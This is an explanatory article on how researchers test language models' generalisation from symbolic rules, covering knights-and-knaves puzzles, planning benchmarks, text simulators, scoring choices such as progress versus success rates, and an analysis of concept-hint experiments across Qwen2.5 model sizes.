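# Testing whether language models generalise from symbolic concepts to new logic and planning tasks

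## What it means to generalise from a symbolic concept

A symbolic concept is a rule, definition or action description, in words or formal notation, that is not tied to any one problem. Examples are "knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie" and the rule in block-stacking puzzles that a hand can pick up a block only when nothing rests on it. A person who understands either rule can apply it to new problems, and researchers want to know how far language models can do the same. They usually test this with logic puzzles, planning problems and text simulators of kitchens and laboratories, where a program can check each answer or action against the rules.

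A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. It writes by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating the step. It calculates the probabilities using adjustable numbers called parameters. A model's size is its number of parameters, so a 7B model has seven billion. A prompt is the text that a user or another program gives the model. It can include a question, instructions, worked examples or a page of rules.

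The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers set a model's parameters. In pre-training, the model processes a very large body of text while an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, often from one task. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an attempt, a person or a checking program scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers have relied on reinforcement learning to build reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer.

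### The formal statement

Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, a paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, put learning from a concept into one line:

$$f_\theta(x, \mathcal{K}) \rightarrow \hat{y}$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $\mathcal{K}$ the concept, $\hat{y}$ the answer, and $f_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$. Hu and colleagues also require $\hat{y}$ to be "semantically aligned" with $\mathcal{K}$, meaning that the answer must agree with the concept. They describe concepts as "predefined and noninteractive", so $\mathcal{K}$ is written before the attempt and stays the same whatever the model does. A tutor's replies or a record of the model's own past attempts could also take the place of $\mathcal{K}$ in the formula, but Hu and colleagues treat those as other kinds of learning.

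The condition is imprecise as stated. No formula determines whether a sequence of moves in a household simulator agrees with a hint such as "look in the places where people usually keep food". For a logic puzzle, however, the condition can be exact.

More seriously, an answer can agree with $\mathcal{K}$ even when $\mathcal{K}$ played no part in producing it. A program that prints the same answer to every puzzle will sometimes agree with $\mathcal{K}$. Evidence that a model used the concept has to come from changing $x$ or $\mathcal{K}$ and checking whether the answer changes as it should.

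### Three routes into a model

The formula also shows where a concept can enter. Original training and fine-tuning both put it into $\theta$. The prompt puts it into $\mathcal{K}$.

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes the same divide as two kinds of memory. Parametric memory is a lossy and biased compression of the training text, stored in the model's parameters. Contextual memory is the current input, and its contents are available only while they remain there. A model pre-trained on hundreds of knights-and-knaves puzzles may solve a new one with no rule in the prompt, whereas a model pre-trained on none would have to rely on the rule as the prompt states it. Fine-tuning also changes parametric memory because, as Lin stresses, it alters the same parameters that already hold the model's knowledge and skills. A tester cannot separate out its effects afterwards,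 and so has to compare the model before and after fine-tuning.

How a model receives information affects how well it generalises, even when the information is identical. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same material either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, then tested them on various kinds of generalisation. Models generalised more flexibly overall from the prompt, but fine-tuning also worked in some cases, such as reversing a relation that was part of a larger structure of knowledge. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found an advantage for fine-tuning on a narrower test. Models learned the grammar of an artificial language from example strings, with up to 32 in the prompt when the two methods were compared, and fine-tuning did better on further strings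 from the same language. The two results are compatible, because fine-tuning can be better for learning to handle more examples of the same kind but worse for learning something that a model must later use in another form. A gain from one method is therefore weak evidence of what another would have achieved.

In practice the routes also mix. Hu and colleagues put a written hint in the prompt for each of six tasks, but every model they tested was already pre-trained, so the hint could only add to what was already in $\theta$. If the hint helps little, the model may have been unable to use it or may not have needed it.

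### A two-person puzzle

The logician Raymond Smullyan named knights-and-knaves puzzles in 1978. They are set on an island where everyone is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. In one example, A says, "B is a knave," and B says, "We are both knights." The task is to work out what A and B are.

If A is a knave, A's statement is false, so B is a knight. B's statement, "we are both knights", must then be true, which contradicts A being a knave. So A is a knight, and A's statement is true, which makes B a knave. B's statement is then false, as a knave's must be.

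Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, write the rule as logic: a person is truthful if and only if that person's statement is true. Let $a$ stand for "A is a knight" and $b$ for "B is a knight". The puzzle becomes

$$(a \Leftrightarrow \neg b) \wedge (b \Leftrightarrow (a \wedge b))$$

and a program can solve it by trying all four combinations.

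| A | B | "B is a knave" | "We are both knights" | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| knight | knight | false | true | No: A is a knight and has lied |
| knight | knave | true | false | Yes |
| knave | knight | false | false | No: B is a knight and has lied |
| knave | knave | true | false | No: A is a knave and has told the truth |

Xie and colleagues keep only puzzles in which exactly one combination passes, so each has a single right answer. For these puzzles, $\hat{y}$ is "semantically aligned" with $\mathcal{K}$ when it makes the formula true.

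### Five grades of unseen

A claim that a model solved "unseen" problems means little unless we know how the problems were new. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli et al., 2022) reviewed 449 papers on generalisation and found no agreement on what good generalisation looks like. For decades the common practice was to split one dataset at random into a training part and a test part, but models with excellent scores on such splits then failed on tests built differently. The island puzzle can be made new in five ways, each of which changes it more than a random split guarantees, or changes it in a different way.

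*A new instance* keeps the rule and changes the statements. For example, A says "We are both knaves" and B says "A is a knave". No knight could call himself a knave, so A is a knave, his statement is false, and B must be a knight. This answer deliberately reverses the earlier one because a model that copied the old answer would then fail. When Xie and colleagues alter the logic of a puzzle, they also accept the altered version only if its solution differs from the original solution.

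*A longer instance* keeps the rule and adds steps. A says "B is a knave", B says "A and C are both knights", and C says "A and B are of the same kind". (A is a knight; the other two are knaves.) Each extra person doubles the number of possible combinations of knights and knaves, from 4 for two people to 256 for eight, the largest puzzles in the core dataset of Xie and colleagues. A longer puzzle does not always need more reasoning, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) tests longer text and more reasoning steps separately. Adding three paragraphs about the island's weather, for example, would lengthen the puzzle without changing its logic.

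*New names* change a puzzle's words but not its logic. For example, every florp tells the truth and every dask lies; A says "B is a dask" and B says "We are both florps". The answer must be the same as in the original puzzle, apart from the names. Testers who replace meaningful names with random strings call this obfuscation. It removes any help a model gets from having read about knights and knaves.

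*A changed rule* keeps the same words but changes their meaning, for example by making knights always lie and knaves always tell the truth. This is the grade that testers most easily get wrong, because applying the new rule to the original two statements produces a puzzle with no solution. If B were telling the truth, both would be knights and therefore liars, which is a contradiction. So B is lying and is a knight. A's claim that B is a knave is then false, so A is also a knight. But that makes B's statement "We are both knights" true, which contradicts B being a liar. The tester therefore has to change the statements as well.

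A better design uses a puzzle that has exactly one answer under each rule. For example, A says "B and I are of different kinds" and B says "A is a knight". B must be lying under either rule, because if A is truthful then B is of the other kind and lies, and if A lies then B is of the same kind and also lies. B's claim is therefore false, so A is a knave. B is a knave under the ordinary rule and a knight under the swapped rule. The correct answer therefore changes with $\mathcal{K}$, even though the wording of the problem $x$ stays the same.

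This way of testing models owes much to *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which altered the default assumptions behind 11 standard tasks to separate general skill from habits that work only on the familiar versions. GPT-4, then a leading model, kept some of its ability on the altered tasks but did consistently worse than on the standard ones.

*A new kind of task* requires the model to use the same concept for a different purpose. Suppose a traveller at a fork meets one islander, who may be a knight or a knave, and wants to find the road to the village with a single yes-or-no question. The traveller can ask, "If I asked you whether the left road leads to the village, would you say yes?" A knight answers honestly, while a knave would lie about the road and then lies about that lie, so "yes" means left from either of them. Here the model has to use the rule to construct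 a question, rather than to sort people into types. A puzzle about warning lights that are either always right or always wrong is not a new kind of task if the lights "report" on one another as the islanders do in the original puzzle, because only the names have changed.

Other researchers divide the scale differently. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) uses puzzles governed by several rules at once, so it needs finer steps: a new puzzle under familiar rules, a new combination of familiar rules, a pair of familiar rules never combined in training, and a rule instance absent from training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes longer problems, the same skill on differently distributed inputs, and complex tasks that require unseen skills. In one of its examples, the model is trained to link two numbers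 in a graph whenever they differ by more than 30. The paper treats a shift away from that training distribution as a test of the same skill, but a stricter reader could call a new threshold a changed rule.

### Applying the rule or recalling similar problems

Hupkes and colleagues classify tests in five ways, one of which is whether the gap lies between pre-training and the test or only between fine-tuning and the test. A puzzle absent from the fine-tuning examples may still appear in the pre-training text, which outsiders usually cannot search. Generating fresh puzzles helps only when there are enough possible puzzles. Xie and colleagues found so few distinct two-person puzzles that they used 200 for training instead of their usual 1,000. For eight people, with statements of the complexity they chose, there are about $10^{24}$. A freshly generated eight-person puzzle is therefore almost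 certainly new to any model, but a two-person one may well have appeared in its training data.

This is why a right answer shows little about how the model reached it. Xie and colleagues compare the model to a student who may do well on the problems in the exam preparation material and then fail when the same problem changes slightly. A model that answers "A is a knight and B is a knave" may have worked through the contradiction, or its training may have included that very puzzle. It may also have picked up a shortcut, such as "whoever claims that both are knights is a knave". The shortcut gives the right answer for B in the example, but it fails when A says "We are of the same kind" and B says "We are both knights", where the only solution is that both are knights. Random guessing also gets a two-person puzzle right one time in four.

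Each level of novelty rules out some of these explanations but not others. A model that solves a new instance cannot be recalling the answer verbatim, but it may be using a good shortcut. If the names are new, it cannot be relying on associations with the word "knight", though it may still have memorised a pattern of who accuses whom. A model can also use both rules and recall. The models that Xie and colleagues fine-tuned memorised many training puzzles and still improved on new ones.

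When a model ignores a swapped rule, it may be unable to apply rules at all, or the association of knights with honesty in $\theta$ may have outweighed the sentence in $\mathcal{K}$. Xie and colleagues suggest the second explanation for the near-zero accuracy they saw on puzzles with flipped roles. A tester can tell the two apart by restating the swapped rule with invented names, which have no earlier meaning to conflict with it.

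## Choosing the tasks and the score

Solving a knights-and-knaves puzzle means applying one short rule to a few sentences, so Hu and colleagues used six tasks to test concept hints more widely. In LogicGrid and NaLogic, the model reads a puzzle and writes an answer. In Plan, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and BabyAI, it works as an agent, repeatedly choosing an action and reading a text description of the result until it reaches the goal or runs out of steps.

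*AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines nine such agent environments in one benchmark, and four of them closely match the agent tasks of Hu and colleagues. Both groups use the same four kinds of planning problem, describe BabyAI's pictures in words and replace ScienceWorld's original subgoals. They probably used the same versions of the tasks, but this is inferred from the similarities, because Hu and colleagues do not cite AgentBoard. Ma and colleagues document their versions in detail, including the prompts.

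### Logic puzzles as clues and as stories

A logic-grid puzzle consists of a few categories of equal size and a list of clues. The solver has to match each item in one category with one item in every other. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo each own one pet (a cat, a dog or a fish) and each visit the vet on a different day from Monday to Wednesday. There are three clues:

- Ben goes on Tuesday.
- Ana does not own the dog and does not go on Monday.
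- The owner of the fish goes on Monday.

Ana must go on Wednesday, which leaves Monday for Cleo, so Cleo owns the fish. Ana does not own the dog, so she has the cat and Ben has the dog. This small grid can be filled in 36 ways, so a random guess succeeds far less often than on a two-person island puzzle. The solver also has to keep track of intermediate results, because the clue about the fish can't be used until the days are known. Hu and colleagues wrote new puzzles of this kind, modelled on older collections such as Mandell's *Fantastic Book of Logic Puzzles* (1986).

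NaLogic puts the constraints inside a story, in the manner of Henry Dudeney's *The Canterbury Puzzles* (1907). The vet puzzle might become: "Ana, who cannot bear to share a room with a dog, spent Monday at sea. The vet saw only one patient that day, and it arrived in a bowl. Ben's turn came the next morning." The deduction is the same, but the model first has to find the clues and work out that a patient in a bowl is a fish. When a model fails on the story, a tester can add the plain clues. If the model then succeeds, the difficulty was in reading the story, not in the deduction. Stories are also more ambiguous, since some people who dislike dogs own one, so a person should check that each story has only one reasonable solution.

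### Planning problems and PDDL

In a planning problem, the solver knows the starting state, the goal and the available actions, and must find a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. Researchers usually write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Hu and colleagues took their problems from the tradition of the International Planning Competition, which Vallati and colleagues described in 2015. PDDL separates the action rules for a whole domain from the objects, starting state and goal of each problem, so the domain is a symbolic concept in the sense of $\mathcal{K}$ and the problem is $x$.

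The action of picking up a block from a table can be written like this:

```
(:action pickup
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (clear ?b) (ontable ?b) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?b)
               (not (ontable ?b))
               (not (clear ?b))
               (not (handempty))))
```

Here `?b` stands for any block. The preconditions, which must be true before the action, are that the block is clear (nothing rests on it), the block is on the table and the hand is empty. The effects are that the hand holds the block, the block is no longer on the table or clear, and the hand is no longer empty. If a precondition fails, the action does nothing.

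Ma and colleagues put rules and states like these into ordinary English, so that a model reads "Shaker1 is on the table" instead of a formula. They use four domains. In Gripper, a robot moves balls between rooms. In Barman, it mixes cocktails with a few containers and can save steps by using a different one each time, which leaves less to clean. In Blocksworld, it rearranges stacks of blocks, and in Tyreworld, it pumps up tyres and fits them to cars.

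These planning problems require attention to order and side effects, because every action changes which actions are possible next. They require almost no outside knowledge, and Ma and colleagues rate them as needing nothing beyond the instructions, which describe every action's preconditions and effects. The baseline prompt therefore already contains the symbolic concept, and a concept hint can add only advice about how to use it.

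Published prompts should be checked for errors before reuse. In Ma and colleagues' worked Blocksworld example, the agent stacks b2 on b3, but the simulator's output places b1 on b2. A few lines later, the list of valid moves includes one the simulator has just rejected. A model that learns the rules from this example would learn something false.

### Three simulated worlds

ALFWorld, which Shridhar and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a set of text-based household chores, such as putting two bars of soap in the bin. The agent cannot see inside a closed cupboard, so it has to explore, and it does better if it knows where people usually keep things.

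ScienceWorld, by Wang and colleagues (2022), simulates school science. An agent might have to boil a substance, test whether it conducts electricity or grow fruit. It needs to know the procedure as well as its surroundings. To find a melting point, it has to heat the substance and take its temperature. Some of these procedures have a strict order. In *SGG-ReflAct*, a paper on splitting an agent's goal into smaller ones, Jung and Jung (2026) used the simulator's own solutions to count the longest chain of actions that cannot be reordered. It ranged from two actions, for comparing animals' lifespans, to eight, for mixing chemicals.

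BabyAI, by Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2019), is a grid of rooms with balls, boxes, keys and doors. The agent sees only a limited area, and descriptions of objects depend on which way it faces, so it has to keep track of its own position. It also has to apply the rule that a locked door opens only with a key of the same colour. The original gave the agent images and numbered moves. Ma and colleagues replaced these with text and added commands such as `go to red ball 1`, for which the simulator finds the route. Their version is therefore an easier test of navigation.

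The samples below come from prompts that Ma and colleagues used and from those in *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025), a study of how agents should reason between actions.

| Simulator | Observation | Action | Next observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | "Robot arm is empty. The b1 is clear. The b2 is clear." | `pickup b2` | "You are holding b2." |
| ALFWorld | "The cabinet 2 is closed." | `open cabinet 2` | "In it, you see a candle 1, and a spraybottle 2." |
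| ScienceWorld | "You pour the contents of the wood cup into the glass cup." | `mix cup containing blue paint and yellow paint` | "Blue and yellow paint mix to produce green paint." |
| BabyAI | "a red ball 1 right in front of you 5 steps away" | `move forward` | "a red ball 1 right in front of you 4 steps away" |

Each simulator accepts only actions that it can interpret and that are possible at that moment, so a model may have the right idea and still fail because it phrases the action badly. Ma and colleagues found that 93.0% of the actions by GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, were valid on the planning problems, but only 22.8% were valid in ScienceWorld. GPT-4 still completed about half of the ScienceWorld tasks, which means many of its invalid actions did no lasting harm. For weaker models, the share of valid actions helps to show whether a low score reflects poor planning or poor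 command of the simulator's vocabulary.

### Success rate and progress rate

The success rate is the share of tasks that the agent completes within a fixed number of steps. The progress rate, which Ma and colleagues introduced, also gives credit for tasks that the agent leaves unfinished. They calculate it in one of two ways, depending on the task:

$$r_t = \max_{i = 0, \dots, t} f(s_i, g) \qquad \text{or} \qquad r_t = \max_{i = 0, \dots, t} \frac{f(s_i, g_1) + \dots + f(s_i, g_K)}{K}$$

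Here $r_t$ is the progress rate after $t$ actions, $s_i$ is the state after action $i$, and $f$ measures how well a state matches a target. The left formula compares each state with the goal state $g$ and keeps the closest match so far. Ma and colleagues use it for the planning problems, where $f$ is the share of the goal's conditions that are true. The right formula applies to ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and BabyAI. It divides the goal into $K$ subgoals, scores each as 0 or 1 and keeps the highest share met so far.

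Take the ALFWorld chore "put a clean egg in the microwave", which has four subgoals.

| Action | Subgoal met | Progress rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| `go to fridge 1` | none | 0 | 0 |
| `open fridge 1` | open the fridge | 0.25 | 0 |
| `take egg 1 from fridge 1` | take the egg | 0.50 | 0 |
| `go to sinkbasin 1`, then `clean egg 1 using sinkbasin 1` | clean the egg | 0.75 | 0 |
| `go to microwave 1`, then `put egg 1 in/on microwave 1` | put the egg in the microwave | 1.00 | 1 |

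An agent that cleans the egg scores 0.75 for progress and 0 for success whether it then stops or throws the egg in the bin, because the progress score is the highest value reached during the task.

Read literally, the formula on the right checks all the subgoals against a single state. An agent that has put the egg in the microwave is no longer holding it, so the total can reach 1 only if a subgoal, once met, continues to count as met. Anyone writing their own scoring program should make this explicit. In ALFWorld, Ma and colleagues detect every subgoal except the last by looking for a matching phrase in the simulator's replies. For the last, they use the simulator's own success signal.

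Under the goal-state formula, an agent's score can rise even as it gets further from the goal. Suppose blocks a, b and c are all on the table, and the goal is to have a on b and b on c. An agent that begins by stacking a on b meets one of the two conditions and scores 0.5. But it now has to take a off again before it can move b, so it is six actions from the goal, up from four at the start.

A goal condition may also be true before the agent acts. Ma and colleagues give the example of a goal with two conditions: block a is on block b, and block b is on the table. If both blocks are on the table, the match is 0.5. They say the progress rate starts at 0, but their formula includes the starting state, $s_0$, so a program that follows it exactly would give an idle agent 0.5. The simplest safeguard is to score an agent that does nothing and report the result next to the model's.

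### What each score is good for

The success rate is easy to interpret, and it measures how often the model finishes the task, which is usually what a user wants. It also leaves the tester fewer choices, because they do not have to decide what counts as a step towards the goal.

The success rate barely distinguishes between models that nearly always fail. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b completed 2.1% and 3.9% of tasks on average, but their progress rates were 18.9% and 24.6%. A concept hint could help a small model with the first half of a chore and still leave its success rate at zero. An all-or-nothing score can also make steady improvement look like a sudden jump when testers compare models of different sizes.

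The two scores can rank models differently. CodeLlama-34b had a higher average progress rate than CodeLlama-13b (30.0% against 25.8%) but completed fewer tasks (7.6% against 10.0%). Ma and colleagues explain that the larger model often omitted the closing "finish" command in tasks that involved software tools. Progress rate is the fairer measure here of whether a model can work out what to do, but the missing command matters if the question is whether someone could rely on the model to do the job. A tester should decide which question to ask, and therefore which score is the main one, before seeing the results.

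To check whether the progress rate agrees with human judgement, Ma and colleagues collected 60 attempts on each of eight tasks, produced by GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-67b. Four of the paper's authors rated each attempt as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% complete without seeing its progress rate. The correlation between their average rating and the progress rate was above 0.95 on every task, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

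This is good evidence that the score puts attempts in a sensible order. It is weaker evidence that equal gains in score are equally valuable, since a correlation can be high even if people value the last subgoal much more than the first. The raters were not independent of the score, because the researchers had defined the subgoals.

Annotators checked samples of the environments, found errors in 10% of the ALFWorld ones and 5% of the planning ones, and corrected these and similar cases. Ma and colleagues also wanted each goal to have only one possible set of subgoals, so they rewrote the instructions for 36 of their 90 ScienceWorld tasks. The original instruction to freeze orange juice, for example, left the agent to find its own method. The new version names the kitchen and lists a metal pot, a freezer, a thermometer and a fridge. This makes scoring easier, but it also reveals part of the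 solution, as a concept hint might, so a further hint has less to add.

A hint can also raise the progress rate by helping with only one step. For example, a hint that food is usually in the fridge may lead the agent to open the fridge sooner and collect 0.25, without making it any better at the rest of the chore. This could affect the main results of Hu and colleagues, who describe their scores as "sub-goal completion or reasoning accuracy". Their ALFWorld figures are therefore not success rates, and the two measures can differ greatly. In tests by Ma and colleagues, Llama3-70b had a progress rate of 29.6% in ALFWorld but completed only 12.7% of the tasks.

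"Reasoning accuracy" on a logic puzzle is similarly ambiguous. A model that gets all the days right in the vet puzzle but swaps Ana's and Ben's pets has four of the six entries right. It scores 0.67 if the tester counts entries and 0 if the tester counts whole grids.

### Success flags that fire too early

Many simulators produce a success flag to signal that the agent has completed the task, but these flags can be wrong. Kim and colleagues found that the flags in ScienceWorld and in Jericho, a collection of text adventure games, could indicate success when the agent had made little progress. In Jericho, the flag sometimes indicated success after the agent had died.

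Kim and colleagues therefore ignored both flags and used the simulators' progress rewards, which run from 0 to 1. They counted a ScienceWorld task as a success if the reward was at least 0.7, and a Jericho task only if it was 1.0. Jung and Jung used the same thresholds and traced the ScienceWorld fault to a function called `getCompleted()`, which can return "true" when the reward is low. They cite Kim and colleagues for the problem, so they did not discover it independently. Both teams kept ALFWorld's success flag.

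The threshold of 0.7 solves one problem but creates a smaller one, because an agent can count as successful without earning full marks. A reward of 0.7 also doesn't mean that the agent has done 70% of the work. Ma and colleagues explain that in ScienceWorld's original scoring, a few main steps carry nearly all the points, while other necessary steps, such as getting to the room where the orange juice is, may earn only one point in a hundred. They wrote their own equally weighted subgoals and counted a task as a success only when the progress rate reached 1.

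A "success rate" in ScienceWorld can therefore mean at least three things: how often the built-in flag fired, how often the reward reached 0.7, or how often the agent met every subgoal on someone's list. Testers can make the result much easier to interpret by publishing the final reward for every attempt, so that readers can apply their own threshold. It also helps to read some of the transcripts counted as successes, which would have revealed the adventurers who died.

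### Test-set sizes and step limits

A test with more tasks can measure smaller changes. The table gives the test sizes used by Ma and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Jung and Jung. The last two groups used the same sets.

| Task | Ma and colleagues | Kim and colleagues; Jung and Jung | Average subgoals or goal conditions (Ma and colleagues) | Effect of one task on the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
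| Planning problems | 60 | not used | 6 | 1.7 points |
| ALFWorld | 134 | 134 | 3 | 0.7 points |
| ScienceWorld | 90 | 211 | 5 | 1.1 points (90 tasks) or 0.5 (211 tasks) |
| BabyAI | 112 | not used | 4 | 0.9 points |

The 60 planning problems are split across four domains, with only 10 to 20 in each, so a result for Barman alone is based on very few cases. The 134 ALFWorld tasks are a standard set with six types of chore: 24 involve placing one object, 18 examining an object under a lamp, 31 cleaning, 23 heating, 21 cooling and 17 placing two objects. One extra success among the 17 two-object chores raises the success rate for that type by almost 6 percentage points. The number of tasks also doesn't show whether the room layouts and types of chore are new to the model, which needs a separate test.

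A task set can be large enough and still be too easy. In the study by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed 93.3% of the ALFWorld tasks with their prompting method. A concept hint can raise that score by at most 6.7 percentage points, so ALFWorld is poorly suited to measuring the effect of hints on strong models, though it remains useful for small ones.

The step limit also affects the score. Jung and Jung allowed 30 steps for each ALFWorld chore and between 10 and 120 for a ScienceWorld task, depending on its type. They also ended a ScienceWorld attempt after ten consecutive actions that the simulator could not interpret. Agents almost never grew plants or fruit, and Jung and Jung blame the limits of 30 and 60 steps on those tasks. That is plausible, but confirming it would require a run with a higher limit.

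Differences of this kind make it risky to compare scores from separate papers, even when the tasks are the same. Kim and colleagues reported that Llama-3.1-8B completed 60.5% of the 134 ALFWorld tasks with their method. Jung and Jung reimplemented the method, ran it with the same model on the same tasks and got 35.8%. The gap of almost 25 points must come from the prompts, the code, the run settings or chance. It is larger than the 14.9-point improvement that Jung and Jung report for their own method on those tasks. A baseline copied from another paper could therefore make a useless hint look effective or hide the benefit of a good one. The tester has to rerun the baseline with the same code and settings as the hint.

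## Giving the model the concept and measuring the change

A tester can measure what a symbolic concept adds by running the same model on the same tasks with and without the concept in the prompt. Hu and colleagues did this with four sizes of one model family. In a second experiment, they had models play games against an opponent. The two experiments gave different results about which models a concept helps most.

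### Hints for six tasks

The four models were Qwen2.5-7B, 14B, 32B and 72B, which Alibaba released in 2024. None of them is a reasoning model. The 72B model wrote a fixed set of hints for each task, and Hu and colleagues added it to the prompts of all four models. The 72B model therefore received its own hints, although the paper describes them as help for "smaller models" from a "stronger teacher model".

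The paper does not include the hints for the six tasks or the prompts that requested them. The only prompt for a concept hint in its appendices is for games. It tells the writer to act as an expert strategist, supplies the rules, and asks for three to five principles, good opening moves, patterns to recognise and mistakes to avoid. A hint written this way is advice, whereas the paper's examples of concepts are definitions, category structures and rule schemata. If the hints for the six tasks were similar to those for games, the one for logic grids may have been something like "start with the clue that fixes a position".

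It is also unclear how many hints there were. Hu and colleagues call them "tailored to each task", which could mean one hint for all logic grids or a new hint for every grid. If each grid had its own hint, the 72B model would have seen the puzzle before writing the hint, and could have given away part of the answer.

Each cell below gives the baseline score and then the score with the hint.

| Model size | LogicGrid | NaLogic | Plan | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | BabyAI |
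|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.36 → 0.42 | 0.13 → 0.16 | 0.14 → 0.17 | 0.27 → 0.29 | 0.16 → 0.19 | 0.40 → 0.42 |
| 14B | 0.51 → 0.54 | 0.14 → 0.18 | 0.32 → 0.34 | 0.30 → 0.32 | 0.26 → 0.29 | 0.41 → 0.44 |
| 32B | 0.53 → 0.56 | 0.17 → 0.20 | 0.33 → 0.34 | 0.33 → 0.34 | 0.33 → 0.35 | 0.46 → 0.46 |
| 72B | 0.54 → 0.57 | 0.21 → 0.23 | 0.33 → 0.35 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.41 → 0.42 | 0.51 → 0.51 |

With the hints, the score rose in 21 of the 24 cells and stayed the same in three (ALFWorld at 72B, and BabyAI at 32B and 72B), although Hu and colleagues write that the hints improved performance "across all model sizes and tasks". No score fell, which would be surprising if the hints had no effect. But the gains are small, and the published scores have only two decimal places, so a reported gain of 0.01 could be anything from almost nothing to almost 0.02.

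### What a hint is worth in model size

Averaging over the six tasks makes the sizes easier to compare. The average combines accuracy on puzzles with progress in simulators, so it isn't meaningful as a score by itself, but it is calculated the same way for all four models.

| | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average baseline | 0.243 | 0.323 | 0.358 | 0.388 |
| Average with hint | 0.275 | 0.352 | 0.375 | 0.402 |
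| Average gain | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| Gain as a share of the baseline | 13% | 9% | 5% | 3% |
| Gain as a share of the points missing | 4.2% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2.2% |

With the hint, the 7B model scores 0.275, which closes about 40% of the gap to the 14B model's score without one. In all three comparisons between adjacent model sizes, the smaller model with a hint scores lower on average than the larger model without one. The 14B model comes closest, at 0.352 against 0.358.

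Hu and colleagues suggest that hints can partly make up for a small model's weaker reasoning. Hints narrow the gap between the 7B and 72B models from 0.145 to 0.127, or by about an eighth. The 7B model with a hint beats the plain 14B model on NaLogic (0.16 against 0.14) and BabyAI (0.42 against 0.41), but scores much lower on the planning problems (0.17 against 0.32). On planning, going from 14B to 72B raises the baseline by only 0.01, while a hint raises the 14B model's score by 0.02.

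The average gain falls steadily as model size increases, but the order of the two smallest models depends on one result. The 7B model's gain of 0.06 on LogicGrid is the largest in the table and almost a third of its total gain. Without LogicGrid, the average gains are 0.026 at 7B, 0.028 at 14B, 0.014 at 32B and 0.010 at 72B. It is therefore safer to say that the two smaller models gained about twice as much as the two larger ones than to say that the smallest gained most.

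The larger models' smaller gains do not seem to come from having less room to improve. The 72B model missed about 61% of the available points, and its hint recovered only 2.2% of those points, compared with 4.2% for the 7B and 14B models.

### Why the simulators gained least

Grouping the tasks by type shows where the gains disappear as models grow.

| Average gain | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
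| Logic puzzles (LogicGrid, NaLogic) | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Planning problems | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Simulators (ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, BabyAI) | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

On logic puzzles the 72B model keeps more than half of the 7B model's gain. In the simulators it keeps almost nothing.

Hu and colleagues attribute the small simulator gains to the nature of the tasks. An agent in a simulator has to explore, control its actions over many steps and connect its words to objects around it, and a text written in advance helps little with these. They suggest that further progress may need richer feedback, fine-tuning through interaction, or better tracking of the world's state.

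A newer result from one of the same simulators is consistent with this. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) covers 250 missions in a text version of BabyAI, which the model Jev attempted with its original prompt and then with fixed instructions added. With the instructions, turns rose from 7% to 28% of Jev's actions, and its repeat rate fell from 0.740 to 0.627. But Jev still failed to notice when an action had no effect, such as walking into a wall, which an agent has to recognise for itself.

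This explanation accounts for gains that are small at every size, but not for the drop in BabyAI from 0.03 at 14B to zero at 32B, since the larger model also has to explore and keep track of its position. The larger models may already have had the information in the hints. A 72B model, for example, probably doesn't need a hint that food is usually in the fridge. A tester could distinguish the two explanations by having the 72B model list useful advice for the task before it sees any hint. If the list contains the hint, then the hint was redundant, and making it richer in the same way would not help.

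### Strategy notes for two-player games

The second experiment used TextArena, a collection of text-based games in which two language models can play each other. Hu and colleagues chose six: checkers, poker, Stratego, noughts and crosses, a nested version of noughts and crosses, and Truth and Deception. In Stratego, players search for the enemy flag among pieces whose ranks they cannot see. In Truth and Deception, one player tries to persuade the other to pick the wrong one of two facts.

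The tested player was a 1.5B, 7B, 14B or 32B Qwen2.5 model, and its opponent was always Qwen2.5-32B. Before some matches, the tested player received a description of the rules and good strategy that the 32B model had written. Each combination of game, size and condition had 20 matches, 960 in all, and the score was the share of matches the tested player won. One match changes that score by 0.05, which is more than all but one of the gains in the six-task table.

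The notes lowered the 1.5B model's win rate in all six games. The loss shrank as model size increased, and the 14B and 32B models won more often with the notes in most games. The largest gains came in Stratego and in Truth and Deception. Hu and colleagues show the win rates in a bar chart but do not give the figures in the text.

They do give some figures for a companion experiment with the same opponent and games. In that one, the player received records of up to three of its own earlier games in place of the notes. The 1.5B model's win rate fell from 0.30 to 0.11 in checkers and from 0.45 to 0.20 in Stratego. The 32B model's rose from 0.6 to 0.8 in Stratego and from 0.6 to 0.9 in Truth and Deception. (A rate of 0.11 isn't possible over 20 matches, so some matches probably went uncounted.)

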